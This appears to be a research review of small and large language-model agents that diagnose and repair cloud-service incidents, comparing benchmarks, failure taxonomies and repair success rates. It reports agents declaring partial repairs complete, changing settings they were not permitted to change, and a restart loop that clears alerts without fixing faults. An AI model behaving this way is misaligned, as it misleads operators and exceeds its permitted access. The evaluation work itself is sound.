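Component scores give the fairer comparison, because FoundRoot wasn't trained to identify the fault type or time. The two models scored about the same on components in three datasets, and FoundRoot led by 20 points on GAIA, the largest dataset. Roughly matching a 14B specialist on three unfamiliar systems is still a good result for a 4B model.

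The test doesn't show how much of the training carried over because it omits untrained Qwen3-4B with the new prompt. Some or all of the transfer could come from the firing rates, which are specific to each system. On the two DejaVu datasets, the trained model was most accurate on the time, and the prompt supplies candidate times directly. Its exact-match scores there were 10.7% and 6.4%, far below the 48.7% on Bank. Harder datasets may explain some of that drop, but an operator should expect much lower accuracy from an adapter trained on someone else's system.

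In *Can a model you host yourself diagnose incidents like a frontier one?*, the vendor Edge Delta reports a similar loss outside the training domain in its own test. A fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.95 on the company's own incidents but 0.71 on generic ones, while GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 on both.

### Size, quantization and the cost of setting it up

Training narrowed the gap between the 4B and 14B models. Lee and colleagues ran both on one 48 GB GPU, at 16 bits per weight and quantized to 4 bits. The accuracy figures are averages over the three OpenRCA systems. A GiB is about 7% larger than a GB.

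| Trained model | Exact match | Weights | Time per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 16 bits | 33% | 7.8 GiB | 44.0 s |
| Qwen3-4B, 4 bits | 31% | 2.5 GiB | 20.0 s |
| Qwen3-14B, 16 bits | 34% | 28.0 GiB | 55.9 s |
| Qwen3-14B, 4 bits | 34% | 9.3 GiB | 25.3 s |

The compressed 14B model looks like the best choice in this group for GPUs with at least 12 GB of memory. It was as accurate as the full-precision version and faster than the uncompressed 4B model. There seems to be a lower limit on size, since Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters reached only 19–20% after training. The method also raised Gemma 4 E4B from 18% to 30%, so it isn't specific to Qwen.

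Preparing the 4B model for all four systems took an estimated 70.3 hours, nearly all on a single GPU. Training on 5,688 pairs took 56.7 hours, and generating the responses took 13.2. Computing the firing rates took 0.4 hours on an ordinary processor. These figures leave out the time and cost of Claude Opus 5's checks.

Those checks also affect confidentiality because they send prompts and responses to a proprietary model, although the trained model can then diagnose incidents without sending telemetry to an outside company. Lee and colleagues used public benchmark data and suggest that a self-hosted model could do the checking in production, but they didn't test this.

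The firing rates need a reasonable amount of history. Cutting the fault-free period to about half a day lowered exact match by at most 3.4 points on average. With only 1.7 hours of history, the score on Bank fell by 29 points. In that short period, 28% of the flagged metrics had never fired, compared with 0.5% under the full history, which made many routine signals look rare. The history can also go out of date if a new release or a change in traffic alters what is normal.

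Incidents with known causes are harder to obtain than historical data. The better prompt works without them, but the training needed 30 for Telecom and 80 for Bank. An operator without such records would have to create them by injecting faults into a test copy of the system.

### OpsAgent and ThinkFL

*OpsAgent* (Luo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) introduces the system that supplied the original prompts. The system runs three agents on a 14-billion-parameter model, one each to identify the fault's time, type and component. The agents read the same evidence, criticize each other's answers and then revise their own.

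The system learns in two ways. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights, using a reward based on whether the answer is correct and how a larger model rates the reasoning. After each correct diagnosis, the agent also writes a short note linking the symptoms to the cause, and it can look up these notes in later incidents.

On OpenRCA, the untrained system scored 8.3%, and learning from 60% of the incidents raised this to 16.5%. With weight training alone it scored 10.5%, and with notes alone 12.8%. That difference is only about three incidents, too few to establish that notes work better. Still, the notes-only score suggests that a small model can gain from past incidents without any change to its weights. Removing the mutual criticism lowered the score to 6.8%, a larger drop than from removing either kind of learning.

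Luo and colleagues also report that, over 53 days in production at the computer maker Lenovo, OpsAgent diagnosed 10,492 incidents with 84% accuracy, as judged by engineers who confirmed the repairs. About 70% of the incidents were routine, such as full disks and badly configured proxies, and accuracy on those was 97%. Accuracy was 54% on the rest, even though the system could retry up to three times after a failed repair.

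The figures are much higher than on OpenRCA partly because the alerts had already narrowed down the problem. The company's staff co-wrote the study, and nobody outside has checked the numbers. A runbook could probably also recognize a full disk, so the 54% better indicates what the language model adds.

*ThinkFL* (2025) describes a model that starts from an abnormal request and follows it through the system by calling tools for traces and metrics. Training rewards the model for ranking the known cause highly. The released versions range from 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

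Lee and colleagues tested the 8B version on four systems, and its exact-match score was zero on all of them. This score was almost inevitable because the model had learned to name only components and left out the fault type and time even when asked for them. Its results on Telecom and Bank are more worrying, because it earned no partial credit there and so never named the right component. It earned a little partial credit on Market and AIOps 2025, which both use the demonstration shop it had trained on.

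After training, FoundRoot still had Qwen3-4B's tendency to choose the component with the most abnormal metrics. On inputs that its developers released, that component was its first choice 72% of the time. FoundRoot was right in 83% of the cases where that component was the true cause and in none of the cases where it was not. Training a model on diagnoses can therefore produce good average scores without teaching it to distinguish a cause from a symptom.

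### Training on live-cluster runs

All of these models learned from recorded data. *AOI* describes Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, trained on runs from AIOpsLab's live clusters. The harness divides the work among four agents. A planner decides what to do next, a second agent runs read-only commands, a third makes changes, and a fourth condenses the output. The researchers trained only the planner.

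Their method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several possible next steps. The planner proposes four actions for the same situation, and a language model scores each one. The training signal for an action is

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

If the scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, the first action gets an advantage of about +1.4, the last gets −1.4 and the middle two get zero. Training then makes the first action more likely and the last less likely. The starting situations came from 23 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model in 2025, had solved.

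On the 63 held-out tasks, training raised Qwen3-14B's success rate from 33.7% to 42.9%, slightly above Sonnet's 41.3%. This is weak evidence that the small model caught up. Sonnet had solved 49 of all 86 tasks (57%), but the researchers put 23 of those 49 in the training set, which left Sonnet with 26 of 63. Sonnet also ran in AIOpsLab's plain ReAct harness, while Qwen3-14B ran in the new one. Without any training, the new harness raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 14.7% to 58.1% on all 86 tasks.

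| Task | Number of tasks | Sonnet 4.5, plain harness | Qwen3-14B, untrained | Qwen3-14B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 22 | 54.5% | 65.5% | 90.9% |
| Localization | 22 | 40.9% | 22.7% | 18.2% |
| Root-cause analysis | 12 | 8.3% | 6.7% | 16.7% |
| Repair | 7 | 57.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

Nearly all the net gain of about six tasks came from detection, where the agent only has to say whether something is wrong. The correct answer to every detection question in the original AIOpsLab problems was yes. If the larger set is similar, a model that had merely become more inclined to answer yes would also score higher. Localization became slightly worse. The trained system repaired one of seven faults, the same as before training, while Sonnet repaired four. The researchers explain that a separate agent writes the repair commands, so training the planner could not improve them.

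The planner learned only from successful runs, despite the paper's title. A second trained model turned Sonnet's failed runs into corrected plans, which the planner received as hints when it tried those tasks again. On the 37 tasks that Sonnet had failed, these plans raised the untrained planner's average success rate from 24.9% to 29.7%, but the trained planner's only from 33.5% to 33.8%. No version of the system repaired any of the three faults in that group.

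## What goes wrong in failed diagnoses

Two agents can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. One that never opened the right log may need a better tool, while one that misread it may need a stronger model. Researchers read run transcripts to tell such cases apart. Lee and colleagues did this for 640 runs of Qwen3-4B, but only on one system. Three other studies each compare several models, and two of them include small models.

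### Failure labels for 310 ITBench runs

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) examines 310 runs of a Codex-based agent on ITBench's reliability scenarios. The agent ran on the proprietary Gemini-3-Flash, the large open model Kimi-K2, and gpt-oss-120b. None of these models is small, though gpt-oss-120b is borderline.

The labels come from MAST, a list of 14 failure types that researchers drew up from more than 1,600 runs of seven agent frameworks. It has three categories:

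- System design covers repeated steps, lost conversation history and failure to recognize when to stop.
- Misalignment covers drifting off the task, failing to ask for clarification, and taking an action that doesn't match the reasoning before it.
- Verification covers stopping too early and wrongly confirming an answer.

One run can have several labels. Sebin and colleagues don't say whether people or a model assigned the labels, and they report no test of how consistent the labeling was.

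| Model | Average recall | Failure types per failed run | Action did not match reasoning | Lost conversation history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 | 31% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 92% of failed runs | 7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12.4% | 5.3 | 94% | 24% |

Recall is the share of true causes that appear in the agent's answer. An answer could list several suspected causes, and wrong ones didn't lower the score.

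The less accurate models had more types of failure per failed run, but size doesn't explain the pattern. Kimi-K2 is several times larger than gpt-oss-120b and had nearly as many types per failed run. Gemini's size is undisclosed, and its average comes from only about 25 failed runs out of 100, assuming most incidents had a single cause.

Some labels were also common in successful runs. Over 90% of Kimi-K2's successful runs contained repeated steps. Repetition can be sensible, since an engineer may also query a metric several times to see whether a service is recovering. Wrong confirmation was a better sign of failure, as it was 52% more common in Gemini's failed runs than in its successful ones. Kimi-K2 often stopped too early or failed to recognize that it should stop. In about a quarter of its failed runs, it drifted off the task, often because a tool returned a minor error and it started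 debugging its own scripts instead of diagnosing the incident.

Sebin and colleagues also try to separate fatal failures from harmless ones, but their article lists wrong confirmation and mismatched actions as fatal in one passage and as recoverable in another.

### How an early misreading spreads

Sebin and colleagues describe gpt-oss-120b's typical failure as a cascade, in which a small early mistake leads to larger ones. They describe it in general terms and don't follow a single run. A hypothetical run on the online shop shows how it could happen:

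1. The agent sees errors at the frontend and checkout. It plans to look up what changed around 14:00, which is the right next step.
2. It requests processor use for every service instead.
3. Payment's processor use is low because no requests are reaching it. The agent takes this as a sign of health and rules payment out.
4. It reads the checkout logs and finds hundreds of refused connections to payment. Having ruled payment out, it blames checkout's own network settings.
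5. The transcript grows until the model loses track of the original alert and its time, so it never returns to the 14:00 release.
6. It names checkout as the cause and confirms this by checking that checkout still has errors.

The diagnosis fails mainly because of the misreading in step 3. The harness sends the whole transcript back with every call, so the false statement that payment is healthy becomes part of the evidence for each later step. The final check is useless because checkout would have errors in either case. Comparing payment's request count with its level before 14:00 would have exposed the mistake.

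This run would get at least three MAST labels, for a mismatched action, lost history and a wrong confirmation. The number of labels can therefore overstate the number of separate problems, and one early check might prevent several of the failures. An average of 5.3 labels doesn't mean gpt-oss-120b has twice as many independent weaknesses as Gemini.

### What Riddell and colleagues found in small models

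*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* is the best source on small models because three of the six models it tests count as small: Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Qwen 3 32B. The other three are Llama 3.3 70B, the 70B version of DeepSeek-R1, and Command R+ (104B). To isolate the models' reasoning, Riddell and colleagues used a program to prepare the alerts, limited each incident to one fault, and did not have the models write code.

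In each run, the model gave three ranked suspects, each with a fault type, a path by which the fault could have spread and a justification. The researchers had GPT-5 label 3,073 transcripts, about 100 for each combination of model, setup and test system. Their 16 failure types fall into three groups. Procedural failures, such as repeating the same steps, are errors in how the model runs the investigation. Diagnostic failures come from misunderstanding the telemetry, such as reading a falling memory metric as a memory leak. General reasoning failures, such as inventing evidence, could occur in any field.

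The table shows how often the main types appeared in each setup.

| Failure | Group | One call | ReAct | Plan, then execute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence too weak for the claim | General | 85% | 85% | 70% |
| Unsupported causal link | General | 84% | 73% | 60% |
| Invented evidence | General | 52% | 44% | 45% |
| Misread metric | Diagnostic | 31% | 28% | 30% |
| Arbitrary choice of evidence | Diagnostic | 28% | 36% | 34% |
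| Fixing on one explanation too early | General | 4% | 24% | 18% |
| Repetition or stalling | Procedural | 0% | 25% | 26% |
| Not revising a disproved claim | Procedural | 0% | 5% | 13% |

The most common failures were at least as frequent when the model was given all the alerts and answered in one call as when it investigated in a loop. The loops also led to stalling and to fixating too early on one explanation.

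To find out which failures matter, Riddell and colleagues compared runs with and without each one:

risk difference = share correct with the failure − share correct without it

Early fixation, stalling, choosing evidence arbitrarily and not revising a disproved claim were most clearly linked to wrong answers. For each of these failures, the share of correct answers was at least 15 percentage points lower when the failure was present than when it was absent, and at most slightly more than half as high. This doesn't prove that the failures caused the wrong answers, because a confusing incident could make a model both stall and guess wrong.

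Weak evidence was the most common failure, but runs with this label had slightly more correct answers, probably because models had to name three suspects. Even a model with a clear first suspect had to name two more, and a poor justification for the third was enough to get the whole run labeled as weak evidence. The number of weakly supported claims is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will be wrong.

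### Errors that five models share

*Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,675 runs of RCA-Agent, covering all 335 OpenRCA cases with each of five models. One model, Upstage's Solar Pro 2, has 31 billion parameters, which puts it in the small size range. The others are gpt-oss-120b and three proprietary models.

Claude Opus 4.5 first read the transcripts freely to find recurring problems, which were merged into 12 types of error. It then read the transcripts again and answered a yes-or-no question for each type. The table gives the share of runs with each of five common errors.

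| Error | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini | gpt-oss-120b | Solar Pro 2 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the data | 66.9% | 69.3% | 67.5% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Skipped relevant metrics or components | 68.4% | 57.0% | 66.9% | 53.7% | 73.5% |
| Took a symptom for the cause | 40.0% | 45.4% | 45.1% | 34.9% | 34.2% |
| Wrote faulty code | 1.8% | 41.5% | 13.4% | 13.7% | 65.5% |
| Analysed the wrong time window | 14.3% | 24.8% | 14.0% | 29.3% | 33.9% |
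| Fully correct answers | 12.5% | 8.4% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 3.9% |

Each of the five models misinterpreted data in at least about two thirds of its runs. The models differ in maker, ability and price but ran in the same agent, so Kim and colleagues conclude that the agent's design is the main problem.

A weak point of RCA-Agent is that the controller receives only a summary of the executor's work, not its code or raw results. If the instruction is to compute network errors during the incident and the executor computes them for the whole day, the summary can still look like a proper answer. The code did not match the instruction in about a quarter of steps with GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

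But the comparison can't establish that the design causes the most common errors. The five models also shared incidents, prompts and a judge, and any of these could produce similar error rates. Misinterpreting data could also be a general weakness of language models. To separate these explanations, researchers have to run the same model in different agents. Bi and colleagues did that and showed how fixed procedures can skip decisive evidence. They found RCA-Agent less accurate than Codex or the SQL agent, but Huang and colleagues saw the reverse with DeepSeek-V4 on OpenRCA.

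The choice of model affects some of the errors in the table. Faulty code appeared in 1.8% to 65.5% of runs, depending on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the code failed to match the instruction in only 0.5% of steps, even though Gemini had the same opaque link between controller and executor as the other models. The design made this mismatch possible, but a capable model mostly avoided it.

### Do small models fail differently?

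Evidence from Riddell and colleagues suggests that small models share the failures of larger ones and have an extra set of their own. When the models had to use tools over several steps, the three small models had far more procedural failures than the larger ones. With the planning setup, 77% of Llama 3.2 3B's runs ended in an execution error, and the rate for Qwen 3 4B was slightly higher. Diagnostic failures varied much less between models, and the Qwen models, both small, had relatively low rates of most types.

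General reasoning failures depended more on model family than on size. Llama 3.2 3B often fixated on one explanation or contradicted itself, but so did the 104-billion-parameter Command R+. The Qwen models made these errors less often, which Riddell and colleagues attribute to training for step-by-step reasoning.

All six are older open models, so the study can't show whether frontier models make the same diagnostic mistakes. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that they do, at least in RCA-Agent, where misinterpretation was almost as common with Gemini 2.5 Pro as with the other models. The comparison is indirect because the studies define errors differently and tested none of the same models.

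Solar Pro 2 does not show the extra failures. It never repeated a failed instruction or ran out of steps, whereas GPT-5 mini ran out of steps in 10.4% of runs. Solar Pro 2's rates for the five common errors were each within or below the range of the other four models. A model with about 30 billion parameters can therefore avoid stalling in at least one harness.

Sebin and colleagues found larger differences between models than Kim and colleagues did, partly because they counted different things. Many of the MAST labels that Sebin and colleagues used describe how an agent conducts a run, such as how it stops, remembers and acts on its own plan. These behaviours also vary widely between models in the other two studies. Sebin and colleagues found repetition harmless, but Riddell and colleagues linked it to wrong answers, because the two studies defined it differently. MAST counts any repeated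 step, including a useful second reading of a metric, whereas Riddell and colleagues counted only repetition without progress.

The same model may also fail differently in different harnesses. In the Codex-based agent, gpt-oss-120b lost its conversation history in 24% of runs. In RCA-Agent, where runs averaged 11 steps across all models, gpt-oss-120b wrote faulty code less often than Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5 mini and had few mismatches between instruction and code. A harness with short steps may therefore suit a model that loses its history in long ones, though nobody has tested this using the same failure labels for both harnesses.

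### What reduced each kind of error

| Error | Effect of a tool, check or changed input | Effect of a stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting data | New prompts made no clear difference | Small |
| Skipping relevant data | A new prompt widened the search but did not improve diagnosis | No clear pattern |
| Mismatch between instruction and code | Sharing code and full output helped | Large with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
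| Faulty code | Not tested separately | Large with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Running out of memory | A monitoring program stopped the crashes | Not compared |
| Stalling | Almost absent with a single call | Less common in larger open models |
| Wrong confirmation or bad stopping | Outside checks proposed but not tested | Wrong confirmation remained Gemini-3-Flash's main failure |

Kim and colleagues tried two new prompts with Claude Sonnet 4 on 70 questions about Bank. One required a hypothesis for each type of metric, and the agent started to examine memory use and other metrics it had ignored. The other described common errors and told the agent to avoid them. The agent mentioned these warnings in its reasoning and then made the same errors. Sonnet was the least accurate of the five models, so a stronger one might have used the advice better.

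RCA-Agent made fewer communication errors when the controller shared its full analysis with the executor, and the executor returned its code and complete output, including error messages. The rate of these errors fell by about 14 percentage points with GPT-5 mini and 15 with Claude Sonnet 4. Runs also took 22% less time because they needed fewer steps.

The effect on diagnosis is much less certain. On 41 Bank cases, GPT-5 mini went from no fully correct answers to two, Gemini 2.5 Pro from one to three, and Solar Pro 2 from two to three. Differences of one or two answers could easily be due to chance.

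Memory crashes were the easiest problem to fix. RCA-Agent keeps loaded data in memory between steps, and agents sometimes loaded the same large dataset again. A small program now stops the code when memory use passes a limit, restarts it and prompts the controller to find a method that uses less memory. This prevented all such crashes in the tests. An operator with one GPU and limited memory could add the same safeguard with any model.

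Misreading evidence is harder to prevent. In Cloud-OpsBench, Wang and colleagues also found that agents retrieved useful evidence but gave it too little weight, or confused related faults, such as a wrong port and a wrong protocol in a health probe. EviRCA, in which the model writes no code, answered some three-element OpenRCA questions correctly, which earlier methods had not done, but Wang, Qin and colleagues still consider misjudged evidence its main difficulty.

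Removing evidence sometimes improved diagnoses. When Riddell and colleagues left out trace-based alerts, the share of answers with both the right component and the right fault type rose by up to about seven points. These alerts were numerous and noisy, and the models focused on which service called which while ignoring other links, such as two services running on the same machine. Leaving out metrics, however, usually lowered localization accuracy by 7 to 15 points.

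Tools for exploring the system map had mixed effects. On the easier test system, at least one of Llama 3.3 70B's three answers gave a valid path for the fault in 73% of ReAct runs with the tools, compared with 61% when it answered in a single call without them. Qwen 3 4B's rate fell from 24% in a single call to 2% with the tools, largely because it seldom used them and made up the paths.

To prevent wrong confirmations, Sebin and colleagues recommend that the harness require outside evidence, such as a cleared alert, before an agent can finish. They also suggest fixed rules for when to stop and a detector for repeated calls. They report no test of these measures on ITBench. A cleared alert is available only after a repair, so it can't help an agent that only diagnoses, and attempting a repair makes other errors possible.

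### What a model judge can miss

Riddell and colleagues tested GPT-5's labels on 30 transcripts, which two of the researchers reviewed independently. They report a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, a measure that corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two labellers agree on 96% of labels and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.96 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or 0.92. This is high agreement, but it comes from only 30 transcripts, about 1% of those labelled. A failure that occurs in 5% of runs would appear in only one or two of the 30, so the judge could miss it every time without lowering overall agreement much. Kim and colleagues checked their judge's classifications by hand but report no measure of agreement.

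A judge's instructions also affect the counts. GPT-5 had to search the alerts up to three times for each piece of evidence a model mentioned, and label the evidence invented if it found no match. In a long list, it could miss a real alert and wrongly label the evidence invented. Kim and colleagues' judge had to decide whether the agent skipped a relevant metric or component. OpenRCA contains over 523 million lines of telemetry, so almost any investigation skips something that might seem relevant, especially to a reader who already knows the answer.

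Broad labels can also hide different problems. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a study of general-purpose agents, compares eight fixed categories with groups formed from detailed descriptions of each failure. The 264 failures in the category "incomplete" fell into 163 groups. Two models with the same rate of "skipped relevant data" could likewise need different fixes.

Finally, some apparent reasoning failures may come from the data. Bi and colleagues screened 542 public cases, some of them from OpenRCA, and rejected 56 because neither a judge model nor an automatic check found any evidence of the fault in the telemetry. Even a perfect investigator could only guess in such a case, but a judge would probably count weak evidence or an unsupported conclusion as the model's failure.

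## Repairing a fault in a live system

Suppose an agent has worked out that the online shop's payment service listens on port 8081 while checkout still sends requests to port 8080. Several reasonable-looking actions would still fail. Restarting payment brings it back with the same wrong setting, and adding replicas only creates more pods listening on the wrong port. Pointing checkout at 8081 would work until the next release of checkout overwrote the change. A repair needs the right operation on the right object, often with the right value, and it has to last without damaging anything else.

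### Choosing an action after a correct diagnosis

*Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tests this step separately. Its benchmark, R2Act, has 302 recorded incidents from OnlineBoutique, the smaller of the two applications in Cloud-OpsBench. The incidents cover six services and eight types of fault. A model reads the telemetry, names the faulty service and the type of fault, and proposes an action, such as restarting a service, raising a memory limit or rolling back a configuration. The action is valid if its operation, target and any required details match an approved plan for that incident.

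Five models ran with retrieval, in which a program looks up related material and adds it to the prompt. Even when they correctly identified both the service and the fault type, they chose an invalid action in 39.5% to 62.0% of incidents.

| Model family | Service and fault type both right | Invalid action after a correct diagnosis | Valid action, all incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 99.7% | 39.5% | 60.3% |
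| DeepSeek | 89.7% | 43.5% | 53.0% |
| Kimi | 99.0% | 47.8% | 51.7% |
| Qwen | 94.7% | 50.0% | 48.3% |
| MiniMax | 92.4% | 62.0% | 36.8% |

Without retrieval, the same model families chose an invalid action after 59% to 75% of correct diagnoses. Qi and colleagues give no versions or sizes for these models. Qwen models alone range from under 1 billion to more than 200 billion parameters, so R2Act can't serve as evidence about either small or large models.

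The errors were concentrated in a few types of fault. Nearly all plans for overloaded processors, failed pods and slow networks were valid, because a restart or an extra replica was enough. About a third of the incidents involved DNS, the system that turns a service's name into a network address. None of the five models produced a valid plan for any of these 96 incidents, although they named the right service in at least 88% of them. DNS incidents accounted for four fifths of GLM's invalid plans.

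Part of this gap may come from the strict format. In 30% of the invalid plans, the operation was plausible but the plan didn't meet the requirements for a complete one. Qwen's DNS plans often left out the address that needed repair. An engineer might easily complete such a plan, though a program couldn't carry it out.

A fixed rule planned repairs about as well as the best model. Qi and colleagues gave a simple program the correct diagnosis and a table that assigns one action to each fault type. Its plans were valid in 59.9% of incidents, compared with 60.5% for GLM after a correct diagnosis. When a basic statistical classifier supplied the diagnosis instead, the plans were valid in 46.7% of all incidents, close to Qwen's 48.3%. The classifier had learned from other incidents of the same kinds, and the program filled in required details from each incident's list of permitted targets. An operator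 with a limited set of known faults could include similar information in a runbook.

Qi and colleagues also re-injected all 302 faults into a live cluster and carried out Qwen's plans. They report 146 recoveries, the same as the number of plans they had already judged valid. But they counted a recovery only if they had judged the plan valid, so the test can't show whether some of the "invalid" plans would have worked too.

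R2Act's faults come from Chaos Mesh, fault-injection software that also appears in some ITBench-AA incidents. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) objects to this kind of injection because it imposes symptoms, such as dropped packets, that end only when the software stops, so the agent has no underlying defect to repair.

### Background noise and failures that outlast their trigger

SREGym has 90 problems on live clusters. Clark and colleagues put real defects into the system, including wrong settings, faulty code, failing system calls and damaged disk sectors. In half of the runs, they also added background noise. Every five minutes, the test program started two unrelated disturbances, such as a pod restart or a network delay, which ended on their own after two minutes.

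The agent submits a written diagnosis and then tries to repair the system. A language model grades the diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions, and its verdicts matched an expert's on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses. A repair passes if the fault is gone and the system is healthy again, which is judged partly by whether users' requests succeed. The older tests, AIOpsLab and ITBench, require only that services are running or that an alert has cleared.

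Each agent attempted every problem three times in both conditions.

| Agent and model | Diagnosis, no noise | Diagnosis, noise | Repair, no noise | Repair, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 62.6% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 59.3% | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 38.1% | 40.4% | 41.9% |

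The best diagnosis score was 72.6% and the best repair score was 78.5%, achieved by different agents in runs without noise. No agent both diagnosed and repaired the fault in more than 60.7% of runs. None of the models is small. In runs without noise using the same harness, Kimi K2.5, a large open model, repaired about half as many faults as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Noise lowered every diagnosis score because the agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real fault but dismissed it as unrelated to the disturbance it was investigating.

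Some of the problems are metastable failures, which continue after their trigger has gone. In one, a hotel-booking application handles 3,000 requests a second. Its services wait only 50 milliseconds for a reply and then retry up to 30 times. A brief burst of processor load makes replies late, so every service starts to retry. If every retry fails, 3,000 requests a second can become more than 90,000 calls a second. The retries keep the application overloaded after the burst ends, so waiting doesn't help, and an agent that looks for the original burst finds nothing wrong.

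The agents usually noticed the retry settings but never identified both the settings and the limited resources that made them dangerous. They did no better with damaged disk sectors. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling in every run and never proposed reading the disk's diagnostic records.

SREGym has 13 problems with such new kinds of failure. Without noise, Claude Code diagnosed and repaired 28% of them, compared with 61% of the 34 problems that Clark and colleagues carried over from AIOpsLab and ITBench. With noise, its score on the new problems rose to 49%. Noise is unlikely to have helped, so the rise is probably chance variation in a score from 39 runs.

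Some of the older problems were also easier than they looked. According to Clark and colleagues, a program that just kept restarting pods could clear the alert in 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems without fixing the defect.

### How Stratus undoes a failed repair

Repairs sometimes succeeded after a wrong diagnosis. In runs without noise, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired 89% of the faults it had diagnosed correctly and 62% of the others. It averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one, which suggests that it often learned from a failed attempt.

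Stratus, a multi-agent system that Chen, Pan and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, can reverse a failed repair before it tries another. The survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) compares Stratus's "transactional no-regression" property to a rollback mechanism. In databases, a transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or all get reversed. "No regression" means that a failed attempt should not leave the system worse than before.

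In the online shop, undo and retry could work like this:

1. The agent suspects that payment is short of memory. It saves the current settings and raises the memory limit.
2. It sends a test payment, which fails.
3. It restores the old limit, so that the next attempt starts from a known state.
4. It corrects the port and sends another test payment. This one succeeds, so it keeps the change.

Without the third step, changes based on wrong guesses would accumulate, and one of them might cause a second outage. The saved state has to include everything the agent may change. Kubernetes' rollback command restores only the pod template, so the agent would need separate copies of ConfigMaps and network policies.

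Clark and colleagues attribute Stratus's highest repair rate to undo and retry, but the evidence is weak. Without noise, Stratus led Claude Code by only three points with the same model, and the standard error of that difference would be about 3.6 points even if all 270 runs of each agent were independent. With noise, Stratus was 15 points behind, possibly because a passing disturbance made some good repairs look like failures and Stratus reversed them, though Clark and colleagues didn't test this. Four of the SREGym researchers also helped build Stratus.

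SREGym can't show how much Stratus's undo mechanism helps a weaker model, because it didn't test Stratus without undo and ran Kimi K2.5 only in Stratus. But Kimi's repair rate was 40%, so undo was not enough to bring it close to Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Some actions can't be undone. *UndoBench* (2026) classifies a new release tag in a code repository as reversible and an urgent message to an on-call engineer as irreversible. A bank transfer lies in between, because a second transfer can compensate for it but the first one still happened. Retrying is also risky if the connection fails after a change takes effect but before the agent gets confirmation. An agent that retries a transfer may then send the money twice, unless the payment system recognizes the duplicate.

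### Correct fixes that still fail

Fu and colleagues built Incident-Arena's 20 tasks on three larger applications: a chat service, an online shop and a business-management system. An agent has an hour and limited permissions. After it stops, the test program sends traffic for three minutes and measures errors, response times and completed requests. A second check, for safety, restarts the affected service or repeats the fault's trigger, and tests whether the repair held, the data survived and the agent changed only what it was allowed to.

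The researchers ran ten models 3,000 times in total, at every available level of reasoning effort. They tested no small models. GLM-5.3, a large open model, ran in Claude Code, and the proprietary models ran in their makers' harnesses. The next table shows results averaged over the effort levels.

| Model | Class | Pass rate | Three passes in a row | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Frontier model | 59% | 41% | $3.28 |
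| Claude Opus 5.5 | Frontier model | 54% | 35% | $2.00 |
| GLM-5.3 | Large open model | 31% | 10% | $1.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Proprietary | 28% | 9% | $1.14 |

Fu and colleagues report a best result of 64.3%, but this is for a single effort level, and they give the figure as 60% or 65% in other passages. The averages are also uncertain because there are only 20 tasks. The 95% interval is 43% to 74% for GPT-6 Astra and 20% to 42% for GLM-5.3.

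The column for three passes in a row is an average over tasks. An agent that passes a task with probability p has a p³ chance of passing it three times in a row. An agent that always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest would therefore score 50% in both columns, while one that has a 50% chance of passing each task would have the same pass rate but score only 12.5% for three in a row. GLM-5.3's low figure means that it repaired few faults reliably.

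Fu and colleagues compared each run's actions with a reference solution. Of the 2,967 runs with usable records, 55% included every action in the correct fix, but only 59% of those passed. The other 672 failed in two main ways:

- In 340 runs, the repair was safe but service had not recovered. Sometimes a queue was still draining when the agent stopped. More often the fault had left behind damage, such as duplicate records, which the agent never cleared.
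- In another 329, the agent failed a safety check, often by spoiling its own repair. For example, it moved a database maintenance job to another time that was still unsafe, or raised a connection limit beyond its permitted maximum.

Incomplete fixes caused about two thirds of all failures by the researchers' own counts, although they conclude that agents mainly struggle to know when to stop. Only 5.5% of runs without the complete fix passed. On tasks with more than one fault, agents made only part of the repair in 595 runs and declared it finished in 549 of them.

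Agents that stopped within two minutes of completing the fix passed 72% of the time, compared with 19% for those that continued for ten minutes or more. The pattern held within 11 of the 12 tasks with enough data. Stopping sooner may not help, though, because an agent that sees continuing errors has a reason to keep working, so a long delay may be a sign of trouble rather than its cause. Agents that made further changes after a complete fix also passed less often, at 53% compared with 70% for those that didn't.

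In about four in ten failed runs, the agent's repair was in place when the agent stopped but did not survive a restart or the next occurrence of the fault's trigger. In almost a quarter of failed runs, the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change, most often in a different part of the system from the fault. A run could fail in both ways.

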